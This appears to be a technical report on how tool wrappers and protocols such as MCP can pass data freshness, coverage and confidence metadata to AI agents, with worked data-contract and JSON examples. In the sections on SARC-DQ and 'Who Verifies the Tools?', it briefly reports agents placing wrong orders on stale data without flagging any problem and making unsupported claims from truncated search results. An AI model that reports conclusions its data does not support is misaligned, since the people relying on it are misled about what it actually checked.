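For search, the nearest experiment used relevance labels instead of numbers. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled retrieved documents as high, medium or low credibility. For five sets of general questions, they based these labels only on relevance scores. Six models without special training, including ChatGPT and several Llama 2 models, answered the questions with and without the labels.

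The labels improved results in 16 of the 30 comparisons and worsened them in 13. Reranking the documents without adding labels worked better than the labels in 20 of the 30. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to use the labels beat all six untrained models on all five sets, so models can learn to use them. But the untrained models are now old, and Pan and colleagues didn't test raw scores. No good study seems to have compared a current agent's answers with and without raw similarity scores beside the passages.

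Raw scores may be of little use to an agent. In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) tested whether the top similarity score could distinguish successful searches from failed ones. On questions that required logical reasoning, it achieved only 0.52 to 0.61 across 11 search methods, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. The gap between the first score and a much lower-ranked one worked better. If one document scores well above the rest, the search has probably found something specific, whereas 25 nearly equal scores suggest it has found only the general topic.

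Holdcroft and colleagues then had Qwen3.6-27B answer 1,384 such questions with documents from each search method. It answered 63.5% correctly overall, 65.8% in the tenth of questions with the highest top scores, and 74.1% in the tenth with the largest gaps. The model never saw the scores, so the experiment supports using the gap in software, as in Chandradevan and colleagues' score-based refusals, but doesn't show whether an agent could interpret it.

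### Choosing how to show a score

| Form | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw number | Helped a fine-tuned model correct some speech | The scale differs between tools |
| Calibrated probability | Helped software choose how many passages to return | Requires examples with known answers |
| Verbal band, such as "low" | Mixed results for untrained models | Too coarse for the checking rule |
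| Marked uncertain words | Worse than unrestricted correction in Naderi and colleagues' test | Many errors have no mark |
| Alternative readings | Often include the right one, but untested in prompts | Use more context |
| Filtering before the model sees the text | Limited the damage to good transcripts | Can leave errors uncorrected or remove useful passages |

When a tool returns alternative readings, the agent can see what is in doubt. In *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025), software for reading manuscripts flagged 236 characters or character groups as uncertain, and the correct reading was among its top three guesses for 127 of them. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a single score may show that an answer is risky without showing what to do about it. But if an OCR tool reports that a quantity is either 30 or 80, the agent can check both against the purchase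 order.

For the delivery note, a useful result would combine a calibrated probability with the alternatives and a decision:

```
{
  "quantity": "30",
  "alternatives": ["80"],
  "p_correct": 0.81,
  "check_required": true
}
```

The harness sets `check_required` from the company's costs, so the model doesn't have to do the calculation. Here, the expected loss is 0.19 × $40, or $7.60, far more than the $0.50 cost of a check. The wrapper should include `p_correct` only if somebody has measured calibration on similar documents. Otherwise, it can keep the engine's score out of the context, and the company can choose a threshold for each field by checking a sample of notes by hand.

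## How data engineering produces quality signals

A wrapper can mark a stock figure as stale or partial only if an upstream program has measured its age or coverage. Data engineers, who build the pipelines that copy data between systems, need the same measurements because a pipeline can load bad data without raising an error. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes several such cases. In one, at Google, a program that recorded the age of web documents in days switched to hours, so a 30-day-old document got an age of 720.

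Engineers call the monitoring of data for such faults data observability. It usually covers five signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Time since the last load | A warehouse has stopped sending counts. |
| Volume | Number of rows | Today's load has 12% fewer orders than usual. |
| Schema | Column names and types | The `units` column has disappeared. |
| Distribution | The range, average or share of empty values in a column | The average document age is suddenly 24 times higher. |
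| Lineage | Which tables feed which others | A failed load affects the table behind `get_stock`. |

Lineage shows which tables and tools a fault affects, but it doesn't detect the fault. It usually links whole tables, whereas the provenance graph for the 40 units traced a single result.

### A freshness check

Suppose a program copies each warehouse's counts into a central table, `stock_counts`, every hour, and `get_stock` now reads that table. Each row contains a part, a warehouse, a number of units and a `loaded_at` time. If a load fails, that warehouse's old rows stay in the table.

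dbt is a tool that builds and tests tables in analytics databases. The check in dbt's *freshness* finds the newest load time with a query like this:

```
select
  max(loaded_at)      as max_loaded_at,
  current_timestamp() as snapshotted_at
from stock_counts
```

The difference between the two times is the table's age, which dbt compares with two thresholds, `warn_after` and `error_after`. The documentation uses 12 and 24 hours as an example. For stock counts, 2 and 6 hours might be suitable. A check at 15:00 could then give these results:

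| Rows checked | Newest load | Age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table | 14:50 | 10 min | Pass |
| East | 14:50 | 10 min | Pass |
| South | 11:55 | 3 h 5 min | Warning |
| North | 06:00 | 9 h | Error |

The whole table passes because `max` finds the one warehouse that is up to date. With the `loaded_at_query` setting, an engineer can write a query that takes the newest load time for each warehouse and returns the oldest of those. Here the query returns 06:00, so the check gives an error. A warehouse with no rows wouldn't be included, so the engineer also has to check that the query covers all three.

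A load that fails halfway can still make a table look fresh, so one of dbt's examples counts only days on which more than 2,000 rows arrived, and another counts only batches marked as complete.

*Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* (Sadalage and Chandrasekaran, 2026) says a freshness check should use the time of the last successful load, not the last change to a value. It applies the same rule to document search, where the age is the time since the search index was last rebuilt. A valve data sheet that nobody has edited for a year would pass, but the check would fail within a day if the indexing program stopped.

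### A volume check and its false alarms

Suppose the company loads its new orders from the three order books once a day. The last ten loads had 1,018, 955, 1,050, 999, 920, 1,045, 982, 1,080, 950 and 1,001 rows, which gives a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 50. Today's load has only 880 rows, because the 120 orders that usually come from the northern warehouse are missing. A simple check raises an alarm if the count is more than `k` standard deviations from the mean:

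```
allowed range = mean ± k × standard deviation

k = 2:  900 to 1,100   880 is outside, so the check raises an alarm
k = 3:  850 to 1,150   880 is inside, so the load passes
```

A larger `k` produces fewer false alarms but misses more faults. The table shows the trade-off if daily counts follow a normal distribution and vary by the same amount when the northern orders are missing:

| k | Good loads flagged | False alarms with 200 such tables | Loads without northern orders flagged |
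|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 9 a day | 66% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1 every two days | 27% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 4 or 5 a year | 5% |

Real counts may not follow a normal distribution, since orders can drop at weekends and jump during a sale. Chebyshev's inequality, one of the results Tu and colleagues use, holds for any distribution but gives a much weaker guarantee. At most 25% of good loads fall outside the range for `k = 2`, and at most about 11% for `k = 3`.

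Tu and colleagues aim for a false-positive rate of around 0.01%, because frequent false alarms soon make engineers distrust the checks. Their program uses a pipeline's past runs to select measures that suit it. If every run has produced exactly 50 rows, one for each US state, a run with 10 rows is almost certainly wrong. If the row count has always varied widely, another measure may work better.

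Fixed thresholds are simpler but often coarse. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes pipelines that AI agents build and run. These pipelines issue a warning when the row count drops by 30% and a critical alert when it drops by 90%. Neither threshold would catch the missing northern orders, which are 12% of the total.

Counting each order book separately works better than tightening the threshold for the total. The northern count drops from about 120 to 0, far outside any sensible range. But 600 checks produce more false alarms than 200 at the same `k`.

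False alarms matter even more if the wrapper passes them to an agent. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, uninformative warnings led the newest models to ask needless questions.

### Data contracts

The people who build a tool often don't run the database behind it, so they need to know what its owners promise. A data contract is a machine-readable agreement between the producer of a dataset and its users. The Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS) defines a format for such contracts, and its current version is 3.2.0, according to Bitol's *Open Standards for Product-Oriented Data Engineering & Management*. Bitol is the Linux Foundation project that maintains the standard. A short contract for the stock table could look like this:

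```
apiVersion: v3.2.0
kind: DataContract
id: stock-counts
version: 1.0.0
status: active

schema:
  - name: stock_counts
    properties:
      - name: part
        logicalType: string
        required: true
      - name: warehouse
        logicalType: string
        required: true
      - name: units
        logicalType: integer
        required: true
      - name: loaded_at
        logicalType: timestamp
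        required: true
    quality:
      - id: all_warehouses_recent
        type: sql
        query: |
          SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT warehouse) FROM {object}
          WHERE loaded_at > CURRENT_TIMESTAMP - INTERVAL '6 hours'
        mustBe: 3

slaProperties:
  - property: freshness
    value: 6
    unit: h
    element: stock_counts.loaded_at

team:
  name: inventory-data
```

The schema lists the columns and their types. The quality rule counts the warehouses that have loaded data in the last six hours and requires the count to be three, which is all of them. Bitol's *Data Quality* also defines ready-made measures, such as `rowCount` and `nullValues`, so engineers don't have to write a query for every rule. The service levels, under `slaProperties`, state how old the data may be, and the `team` section names the owner to contact when something breaks.

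At 15:00, the table meets the freshness service level because the eastern counts are ten minutes old, but it breaks the quality rule because only two warehouses have recent counts.

A contract has no effect until a program runs its checks, and that program may not support every rule. Data Contract CLI, a command-line tool that tests data against ODCS contracts, checks only two service levels, `freshness` and `retention`. It treats `latency` as documentation and skips it without failing the run, according to the tool's *Define your Service Levels*. Yet Bitol's *Service-Level Agreement (SLA)* lists `latency` as the preferred name for freshness, so an engineer who follows this advice would get no freshness check from the tool.

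Sadalage and Chandrasekaran describe a pricing agent that quotes an outdated price of $49.99, and give a contract with a 24-hour `latency` limit that should have prevented the error. But they also recommend starting with Data Contract CLI, which would skip that limit and could still report a successful run.

### From a breach to a field in the tool result

A wrapper could turn the broken quality rule into a field in four steps:

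1. A scheduled job runs the contract's checks and saves each outcome with the name of the rule and the time.
2. When the agent calls `get_stock`, the wrapper looks up the latest outcomes for `stock_counts`.
3. The wrapper checks whether the breach affects this request. The missing northern load affects a total for all warehouses but not a count for the eastern warehouse alone.
4. It finds the load times of the rows it has added up and includes the oldest one in the result.

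Suppose the eastern warehouse has 18 units of B-114, the southern has 22, and the northern had 45 at its last load. The agent could then receive this result:

```
{
  "units": 85,
  "as_of": "2026-10-07T06:00:00Z",
  "outdated_part": {"warehouse": "north", "units": 45},
  "source_check": {
    "rule": "all_warehouses_recent",
    "outcome": "fail",
    "detail": "2 of 3 warehouses loaded in the last 6 hours",
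    "checked_at": "2026-10-07T15:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

The agent can see that 45 of the 85 units come from a nine-hour-old count. If a customer wants 60, the agent should recheck the northern warehouse before promising that many.

If the wrapper finds no saved outcome, it should report `unknown`, not `pass`. Bitol is drafting a format for check results, the Open Observability Results Standard, with six outcomes: pass, fail, warn, error, skip and unknown. These could distinguish a skipped `latency` check from a successful one. Each result also names the contract and rule it refers to. The draft is at version 0.8.1, and Bitol advises against using it in production before version 1.0.0.

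Lineage software may already provide some measurements. OpenLineage, a standard for lineage records, includes a *Data Quality Metrics Facet* with fields for a dataset's row count and the time of its last change. The facet's `captureDate` field gives the time of the measurement, so the wrapper can also calculate how old the check is.

### Quality signals for agents

*ODCS v3.2 and ODPS v1.1* (2026) describes the `context` block that ODCS 3.2 added for AI agents. The block can contain instructions for using the data, approved answers to common questions, and constraints such as "Always aggregate to at least country level." For the stock table, a constraint could bar agents from promising units based on a count more than six hours old. But the block contains fixed guidance, so an agent still needs the age of the current count to follow that rule.

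Sadalage and Chandrasekaran propose keeping bad data away from agents altogether. New data has to pass the contract's checks before it enters the store that agents can read, and data that fails goes into quarantine for a person to review. When an agent looks for a quarantined price, it should answer that it has no current pricing data.

A check on arrival can't catch data that becomes stale later, and it doesn't run if the pipeline stops and no new data arrives, so the tool has to check the data's age again when the agent reads it. If the tool withholds a record, it also has to report that instead of returning an empty result.

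*SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) tested what such a gate can detect. Agents ordered stock in a simulation where the best quantity depended on the unit price, and some prices were out of date or otherwise wrong. The agents saw the values but not the metadata. Across four Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to the far more expensive Fable 5, about 60% of the faults that the paper classed as visible only in metadata led to a materially wrong order, and no agent flagged a problem with the data.

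In an earlier pilot, an agent with a simpler prompt made none of these errors, but only because it barely considered the price when placing orders. Any test of whether agents resist bad data must therefore first confirm that they use the data.

Besanson then compared a checker that saw only the values with a gate that applied fixed rules to the metadata and schema. The table shows the share of faults each detected:

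| Fault | Values only | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated price | 0% | 100% |
| Changed schema | 0% | 100% |
| Missing mandatory field | 72% | 100% |
| Changed unit | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong but plausible value | 0% | 0% |

The gate got perfect scores mainly because its rules matched the faults in the simulation. It had no rule that caught a changed unit or a plausible wrong value. It could replace a bad value with a known good one, but it did not recover the losses across the full set of faults. The study is a single-author working paper on a synthetic task, so its percentages don't predict how well a gate would work on a company's own data.

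### Why a passing table can still give a wrong answer

Data engineers' checks usually describe a whole table at a scheduled time, while an agent needs to know about one answer now. Suppose today's order load is missing five orders, all for the C-207 valve. The table has 995 rows instead of 1,000, well within the range for any `k` above. The load is recent, the columns are correct, and all three order books have sent data. But `find_orders(part="C-207")` returns an empty list, and the agent scraps valves that customers have ordered.

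Checks on the table also cannot detect a mistake in the query, such as a search for `C207` instead of `C-207`. The wrapper should therefore not report a passed check as `"verified": true`, because an agent could take that to mean the answer was checked. A field name such as `source_check` is safer.

A wrapper can also withhold too much. If it withholds all results from the table when the northern load fails, it blocks every count for the eastern warehouse, even though those counts are still correct.

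Some table-level checks become more useful when the wrapper applies them to the rows behind an answer. For part B-114, it can find the oldest `loaded_at`, count the warehouses that have a row, and look for empty values in `units`. These checks take little compute because they cover only a few rows.

A volume check is harder to narrow this way. A part that sells twice a month has no normal daily count, so zero orders today is not suspicious. To find the missing C-207 orders, the wrapper would need a count for the same part from another system, such as open orders in the company's billing records.

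## What agent tool protocols can carry

A wrapper that has the age and coverage of a stock count must still send them to the harness, which must put them into the agent's context. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for the first step. The wrapper acts as an MCP server, which offers tools, and the harness contains an MCP client, which calls them. The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 is its largest since launch, according to Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026), and added fields that specify how long a client may reuse some responses.

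MCP has many rules about what the client and server send each other but few about what the client shows the model. The client can therefore receive a field without passing it to the model.

### The fields of a tool result

The table combines the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) with the data types in the official Python library, Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*:

| Field | Required in a tool result? | Main reader | Rule on showing it to the model |
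|---|---|---|---|
| `content` | Yes | Model | None |
| `structuredContent` | Only if the tool declares an output schema | Harness or model | None |
| `isError` | No (absent means `false`) | Harness and model | Clients should pass on the tool's error |
| `annotations` | No | Client | None |
| Resource link | No | Client or model | None |
| `_meta` | No | Client | None |
| `resultType` | Yes | Client | None |
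| `nextCursor` | Not a standard field of tool results | Client | None |
| `ttlMs`, `cacheScope` | Not standard fields of tool results | Client's cache | None |

The only rule about what the model is shown concerns errors. If a tool or an API behind it fails, the server sets `isError` to `true` and describes the problem in `content`, and the client should pass the error to the model. Problems with the request itself, such as an unknown tool name, produce a protocol error, which the client may keep from the model. A server that reports a warehouse timeout as a protocol error therefore risks hiding it from the agent. `isError` is also a yes-or-no field, so it can't show that two of three warehouses responded.

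The name `resultType` is misleading in this respect. In the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), `complete` means the request succeeded and the response is final. The sum from two warehouses would also be marked `complete`. The other core value, `input_required`, lets a server request information from the user before it finishes a call. A customer lookup could use it for the street check in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so the model wouldn't have to relay the question.

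An output schema describes the structured content that a tool returns. It is optional, but if a tool has one, the server must return results that match it and the client should check that they do. If the schema makes `as_of` a required field, a server that omits it violates the protocol, but the client's check can't show whether the time given is correct.

Servers should also repeat structured content as text, for clients that don't read the structured version. In Model Context Protocol's own example of a user list, the structured content has an ID, a name and an email address for each user, but the text leaves out the IDs. If a harness passed only the text to the model, the model wouldn't get the IDs. It would also miss `as_of` if a server left that out of the text.

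Structured content used to be a JSON object, which is a set of named fields. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, it can now be any JSON value, including a bare list. A bare list of orders has no place for a field like `has_more`, which shows whether there are more orders to fetch, so designers should keep using an object.

MCP also lets servers offer resources, which are files or records that a client reads by address. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) forbids servers from returning an empty list for a resource that doesn't exist, because the client couldn't tell a missing resource from an empty one. Tool results have no such rule, so `find_orders` can return an empty list for any of the reasons that made scrapping the valves unsafe.

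### Annotations, links and `_meta`

Each block of content can have three optional annotations, which are hints for the client. `audience` lists the intended readers, and clients can use it as a filter. If a server marks a staleness notice for `user`, the client may leave the notice out of the model's context. `priority` runs from 0 (optional) to 1 (effectively required), and clients can use it to decide what to include. A designer could give the notice a priority of 1, though clients can ignore that value.

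`lastModified` is the only standard timestamp that a tool result can contain, and it is loosely defined. The examples in an earlier draft of the Model Context Protocol schema are the time of the last activity in an open file and the time when the resource was attached. The second is closer to a fetch time, but neither is the time when the inventory service read the warehouses.

A resource link gives a resource's address and name, so a tool can return a short answer and link to the full record. The client can also subscribe to a resource and receive a notification when it changes. An agent that decides at 10:00 and orders at 15:00 could learn this way that the stock has changed in between. The notification contains only the address, so the client has to read the record again to get the new stock count.

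`_meta` holds metadata under names such as `com.example/etag`, where the prefix shows who defined the field. It suits values that only software needs, such as the entity tag for a conditional write. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers should also use it to give their name and version, but this information is unverified and shouldn't be the basis for security decisions. `_meta` can also carry trace identifiers for OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software. An engineer could use them to connect a tool call with the service's logs, but they don't record which warehouse counts went into the sum.

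### Cursors for tools but not for orders

Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) defines cursors for the four operations that list a server's tools, prompts, resources and resource templates, but not for tool calls. A list response may include a `nextCursor`, and clients should treat its absence as the end of the list. If a server cuts the list short and omits the cursor, the list looks complete.

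None of these operations has a field for the total number of items. MCP does define `total` and `hasMore` for argument completion, where a server suggests values for a field that someone is filling in, so a server can report that it left out some suggestions. It has no standard way to report that it left out 82 orders.

The official C# library can automatically fetch every page for the four list operations, according to its guide, Model Context Protocol's *Pagination*. But if `find_orders` returns its own cursor, the model usually has to detect it, copy it and make another call. Petrova and colleagues never saw coding agents do this.

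Some libraries help developers add cursors to their tools. The one described in Docs.rs' *Module pagination* encodes a numerical offset as an opaque string, so the next page can still skip an order if someone deletes an earlier one between requests.

### The caching rules

Six operations must include caching hints in every complete response, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching*. Besides the four list operations, they are `resources/read`, which returns a resource's contents, and `server/discover`, which returns a server's capabilities. `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat the response as fresh. `cacheScope` is `public` if a cache may give the response to any user and `private` if it may reuse it only for the same authorization. The client notes when it received the response and applies this test:

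```
fresh while   now < t_received + ttlMs
```

Once a response's freshness period ends, the client should fetch the response again when it next needs it. If the fetch fails, the client may use the old copy. A change notification from the server ends the freshness period early.

Each page of a list has its own caching period, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other. If someone deletes an item on the first page after the client has cached that page, the cached page still shows the item, and a cursor that encodes an offset can skip a different one. A client that needs a consistent list should fetch it again from the first page.

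Clients don't have to use the hints. The official Python client uses them by default, but it never keeps a response for more than 24 hours or uses an expired copy after an error, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. The client caches only the first page of a list, so it could still combine an old first page with a new second one.

The data types confirm that these rules don't cover tool results. In the Python library, `CallToolResult` doesn't inherit from the type that has the two hints. GenMCP, an Elixir library, generates its version from the protocol's schema, and that version has only five fields: `_meta`, `content`, `isError`, `resultType` and `structuredContent`. A server may add its own `ttlMs`, because results can contain extra fields. But the Python models in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28* ignore fields they don't recognise, so a client that uses those models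 would probably discard it.

### Why tool results have no expiry time

*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), a proposal known as SEP-2549, introduced the hints for four reasons. Clients previously learned about new tools from notifications, which need a long-lived connection that many programs struggle to maintain. Servers had to support notifications even if their tools rarely changed. Notifications also don't show how stable a list is, so a list that changes daily looks the same as one that changes every second. Finally, expiry times already worked in HTTP and the internet's domain name system (DNS).

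McCaffrey put the hints in the response body because MCP also runs over connections without HTTP headers. A comment in the proposal's code lists `public` as the default for `cacheScope`, but according to the text, no default is safe. The Python library uses `private`.

The proposal doesn't explain why it leaves out tool results. One likely reason is that a tool call can change something. If a client answered a `place_order` call from its cache, the order would never reach the warehouse. A server can label a tool read-only, but clients must not rely on that label unless they trust the server. These are good reasons for a client not to reuse tool results automatically, but they don't apply to a field that only gives a result's age.

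The Model Context Protocol gives advice on expiry for one kind of tool result, a handle that later calls use to refer to something the tool created, such as a shopping basket. It recommends stating in the tool's description how long the handle lasts, and returning an error that explains the problem when a call uses an expired handle. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, agents often ignored a limit that appeared only in a description, so it would be safer to put the expiry time in the result as well.

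### Time spent in earlier caches

MCP measures a response's freshness from when the client receives it, so time already spent in a cache isn't counted. HTTP accounts for this time with the `Age` field, which the recipient subtracts from the freshness lifetime.

Suppose a server sends a list of tools at 10:00 with a `ttlMs` of 300,000, or five minutes. A shared gateway stores the list and passes it to a client at 10:04. If the gateway leaves `ttlMs` unchanged, the client treats the list as fresh until 10:09. With HTTP, the gateway would add `Age: 240`, and the list would expire at 10:05. This difference is an inference from the published rules, which let shared caches store public responses but define no age field and don't require a gateway to reduce `ttlMs`. A gateway could reduce it anyway, as DNS servers do when they answer from a cache.

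The problem is much larger for the stock count. If the company offered it as a resource, the server could read the nine-hour-old sum from the inventory cache at 15:10 and send it with a `ttlMs` of 900,000. The client would treat it as fresh until 15:25. A server that gets its data over HTTP should send only the time that remains:

```
ttlMs = 1000 × max(0, lifetime - current age)
      = 1000 × max(0, 900 - 32,400)
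      = 0
```

The client should then treat the count as stale immediately. But the Python library also sends 0 when a developer hasn't chosen a value, so a 0 doesn't show that the count is old. Anyone who wants to know the count's age still needs `as_of`.

### The stock result as an MCP response

With standard fields where they exist, the response to `get_stock` could look like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
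  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "isError": false,
    "structuredContent": {
      "units": 40,
      "as_of": "2026-10-07T06:10:00Z",
      "stale_on_return": true,
      "status": "partial",
      "not_answered": ["north"]
    },
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "{\"units\": 40, \"as_of\": \"2026-10-07T06:10:00Z\", \"stale_on_return\": true, \"status\": \"partial\", \"not_answered\": [\"north\"]}"
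      },
      {
        "type": "resource_link",
        "uri": "stock://parts/B-114",
        "name": "Stock record for B-114",
        "annotations": {"lastModified": "2026-10-07T05:50:00Z"}
      }
    ],
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo":
        {"name": "inventory", "version": "3.2.0"},
      "com.example/etag": "b114-r881"
    }
  }
}
```

All five fields in `structuredContent` are custom, and they contain everything the agent needs to know about the count's age and coverage. The standard fields show only that the call succeeded, how the responding server identified itself, and when the linked record last changed.

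The harness should give the model either the structured content or its text copy, since including both would use context on the same content twice. It should leave out `resultType`, because a model that reads `complete` beside `partial` could mistake a partial count for a full one.

The tool's output schema can make the custom fields mandatory and define them:

```
"outputSchema": {
  "type": "object",
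  "required": ["units", "as_of", "stale_on_return",
               "status", "not_answered"],
  "properties": {
    "as_of": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "When the service read the oldest count in the total"
    },
    ...
  }
}
```

### Agent2Agent and HTTP problem details

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent give a task to another. The task has a state, such as completed, failed or waiting for input, and the state can have a timestamp. The second agent returns its results as artifacts, which can have free-form metadata. If the second agent reported the 40 units, the timestamp would show when the task reached its current state, perhaps 15:10. The age of the count would again need a custom field.

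For errors, HTTP has a standard format called problem details, defined in RFC 9457. Its main fields are a type, a title, a status code and an explanation, and services can add their own. If the inventory service refused to return a partial sum, it could send this:

```
{
  "type": "/problems/warehouse-timeout",
  "title": "A warehouse did not answer",
  "status": 504,
  "detail": "The northern warehouse timed out.",
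  "not_answered": ["north"]
}
```

The type identifies the kind of problem, so software can react without interpreting the explanation. An MCP server can copy the explanation and the added field into `content` and set `isError` to `true`. That would preserve the cause, which three successive programs lost in Wu's account of the "502: Bad Gateway" message. But the problem details format describes errors, so it doesn't help when a service returns the 40 with status 200.

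### Standard fields or each tool's own schema

Standard fields would let a harness handle many tools in the same way. Suppose a company never wants to promise stock based on a count more than an hour old. The harness could enforce this with one rule if every tool used `as_of`, but if one tool uses `as_of`, another `timestamp` and a third `retrieved`, somebody has to find out what each one means and write a separate rule for it. Software that generates wrappers could also copy standard fields automatically, which might prevent omissions like those in Zhao and colleagues' survey, where 73 wrappers dropped an indication that more records existed.

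However, a standard field can be present and still contain no information. MCP requires `ttlMs` on every tool list, so the Python library fills in 0 when developers don't set a value. That default is safe for a cache because it only causes extra requests. A required coverage field would have no equally good default. A default of `complete` would sometimes be wrong, and with a default of `unknown`, the field would nearly always contain that value and agents would learn little from it.

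Coverage also means different things for different tools. A stock count covers warehouses, a document search covers an index, and a customer lookup may cover only the records that one account can see. A shared field would have to be vague enough to fit all of these, while a stock tool's own schema can include a field for missing warehouses. A standard field can also disappear if no program depends on it, as happened with HTTP's `Warning` header.

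The time when the service read the source is the better candidate for a standard field, because it means much the same for every tool that reports a current state. The field could be optional, so that a wrapper without this information can omit the value instead of returning a made-up one. Coverage could have a standard name and a few standard values, with the details left to each tool.

MCP allows extensions that define additional fields, and clients and servers can declare which extensions they support. An extension for result metadata could also require the client to include these fields whenever it shows the result to the model, which the core protocol does not require. Until clients support an extension like this, designers should put the fields the agent needs in both the structured content and its text copy.

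## Concise output and the cost of metadata in context

Providers measure and bill text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The bare result `{"units": 40}` takes only a few tokens, and the five-field version takes many more. The extra tokens stay in the context, where the model processes them again at every later step. Most advice on tools for agents favours shorter results, so a designer has to know how many tokens each metadata field adds and which fields are useful enough to include.

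### How SWE-agent kept output short

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, introduced the term agent-computer interface for the commands an agent can use and the format of the responses. Their agent fixed reported bugs in Python software. People can skip irrelevant text on a screen, but a model has to process all of it, so the team built an interface that returned less than an ordinary command line:

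- The file viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time. It also gave the file's total length and the number of lines above and below the visible part.
- A search listed up to 50 matches. If it found more, it listed none and suggested a more specific query.
- The editor rejected changes that introduced syntax errors and showed the agent what was wrong.
- When a command succeeded without printing anything, the agent received the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output".
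- The harness kept the last five tool results in full and reduced each older one to a single line.

The line counts and the success message are metadata about the result's coverage and status, so even this early concise interface used some tokens on metadata.

Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bugs:

| Interface | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
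| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No check for syntax errors | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| All old results kept in full | 15.0% |
| Ordinary command line only | 11.0% |

Agents did worse when the interface showed too little, as well as when it showed too much. Search that showed one match at a time did worse than no search commands, because agents stepped through every match and used up their budget or context. A difference of three points is only nine bugs, so the smaller effects could be due to chance. SWE-agent's headline gain of 10.7 points is over a command-line agent that had no worked example in its prompt. With the example, the gap is 7 points. The ablations didn't test the line counts or the success message separately.

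### What has changed since 2024

The same team now recommends a much simpler agent by default. According to SWE-agent's *Nano SWE Agent*, a lot of the special interface "is not needed at all" with newer models. The simple agent's only tool is bash, a standard command line, and it keeps its whole history, yet it fixes over 74% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. This score isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which came from a different set of 300 bugs.

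How much a model gains from special tools depends on the model. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran four models in one harness, either with tools for reading, searching and editing files or with bash alone. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Model | Bug fixing, tools | Bug fixing, bash | Terminal tasks, tools | Terminal tasks, bash |
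|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

With newer models, the harness mainly affects cost. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models solved about as many tasks with bash and no system prompt as they did in Claude Code or Codex, two commercial coding harnesses. The commercial harnesses often cost twice as much, partly because their instructions and tool descriptions are longer.

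These results don't mean that strong models can do without metadata. A coding agent that sees part of a file can count the remaining lines with another command, but an agent can't find out when the inventory service read the warehouses if the wrapper has discarded the time.

### Anthropic's advice on short results

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommended that tools return only "high signal information". A tool can offer a `response_format` parameter with the values `concise` and `detailed`. In Anthropic's example, a detailed result for a Slack thread takes 206 tokens and a concise one takes 72. The concise result includes the messages but omits the identifiers, which an agent needs only for further calls, such as fetching the replies.

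Anthropic also advises replacing opaque identifiers with meaningful names or simple numbers, like the short aliases described earlier for citations. It reports that this made Claude more precise in retrieval tasks, but gives no figures. Claude Code limits tool results to 25,000 tokens by default. When a tool truncates a result, its message should suggest a next step, such as a filter or a narrower search. In Kumar and Pandey's data, agents narrowed their requests more often after such advice.

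Taken literally, this advice conflicts with adding metadata. A developer who wants the shortest stock result will drop `as_of` and the note about the missing warehouse first, because the answer looks complete without them. But Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends the smallest set of tokens that makes the desired outcome likely, and lists timestamps and file sizes among the signals that help an agent decide what to read. By that standard, the concise format can leave out a message's identifier but should keep any field that changes what the agent may conclude.

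A few added words can make a large difference to what agents claim. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an archive search that matched 4,772 documents, returned 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". In the paper's study of 1,200 runs with three model families, adding the missing information about search coverage, totals and estimated values reduced agents' unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points. However, the new wording also included instructions on how to behave, so the added information alone may have had a smaller effect.

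### What sixty tokens cost

Suppose each tool result has 60 tokens of metadata and the agent makes 100 calls. A model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness sends the whole history each time. The first result's metadata therefore goes to the model 100 times, the second's 99 times, and so on:

```
added to the context = 60 × 100                  =   6,000 tokens
sent as input        = 60 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100)
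                     = 60 × 100 × 101 / 2        = 303,000 tokens
```

The second figure grows with the square of the number of calls, so twice as many calls cost about four times as much.

Prompt caching makes most of this much cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the text so far and charges a lower price when the next request begins with the same text. Park and colleagues list prices for Claude Opus 5.5 on Amazon's cloud service of $4.40 per million ordinary input tokens, $5.50 for writing tokens to the cache and $0.22 for reading them back. At these prices, the metadata costs:

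```
without caching:  303,000 × $4.40 / 1,000,000 = $1.33

with caching:
  first time        6,000 × $5.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.033
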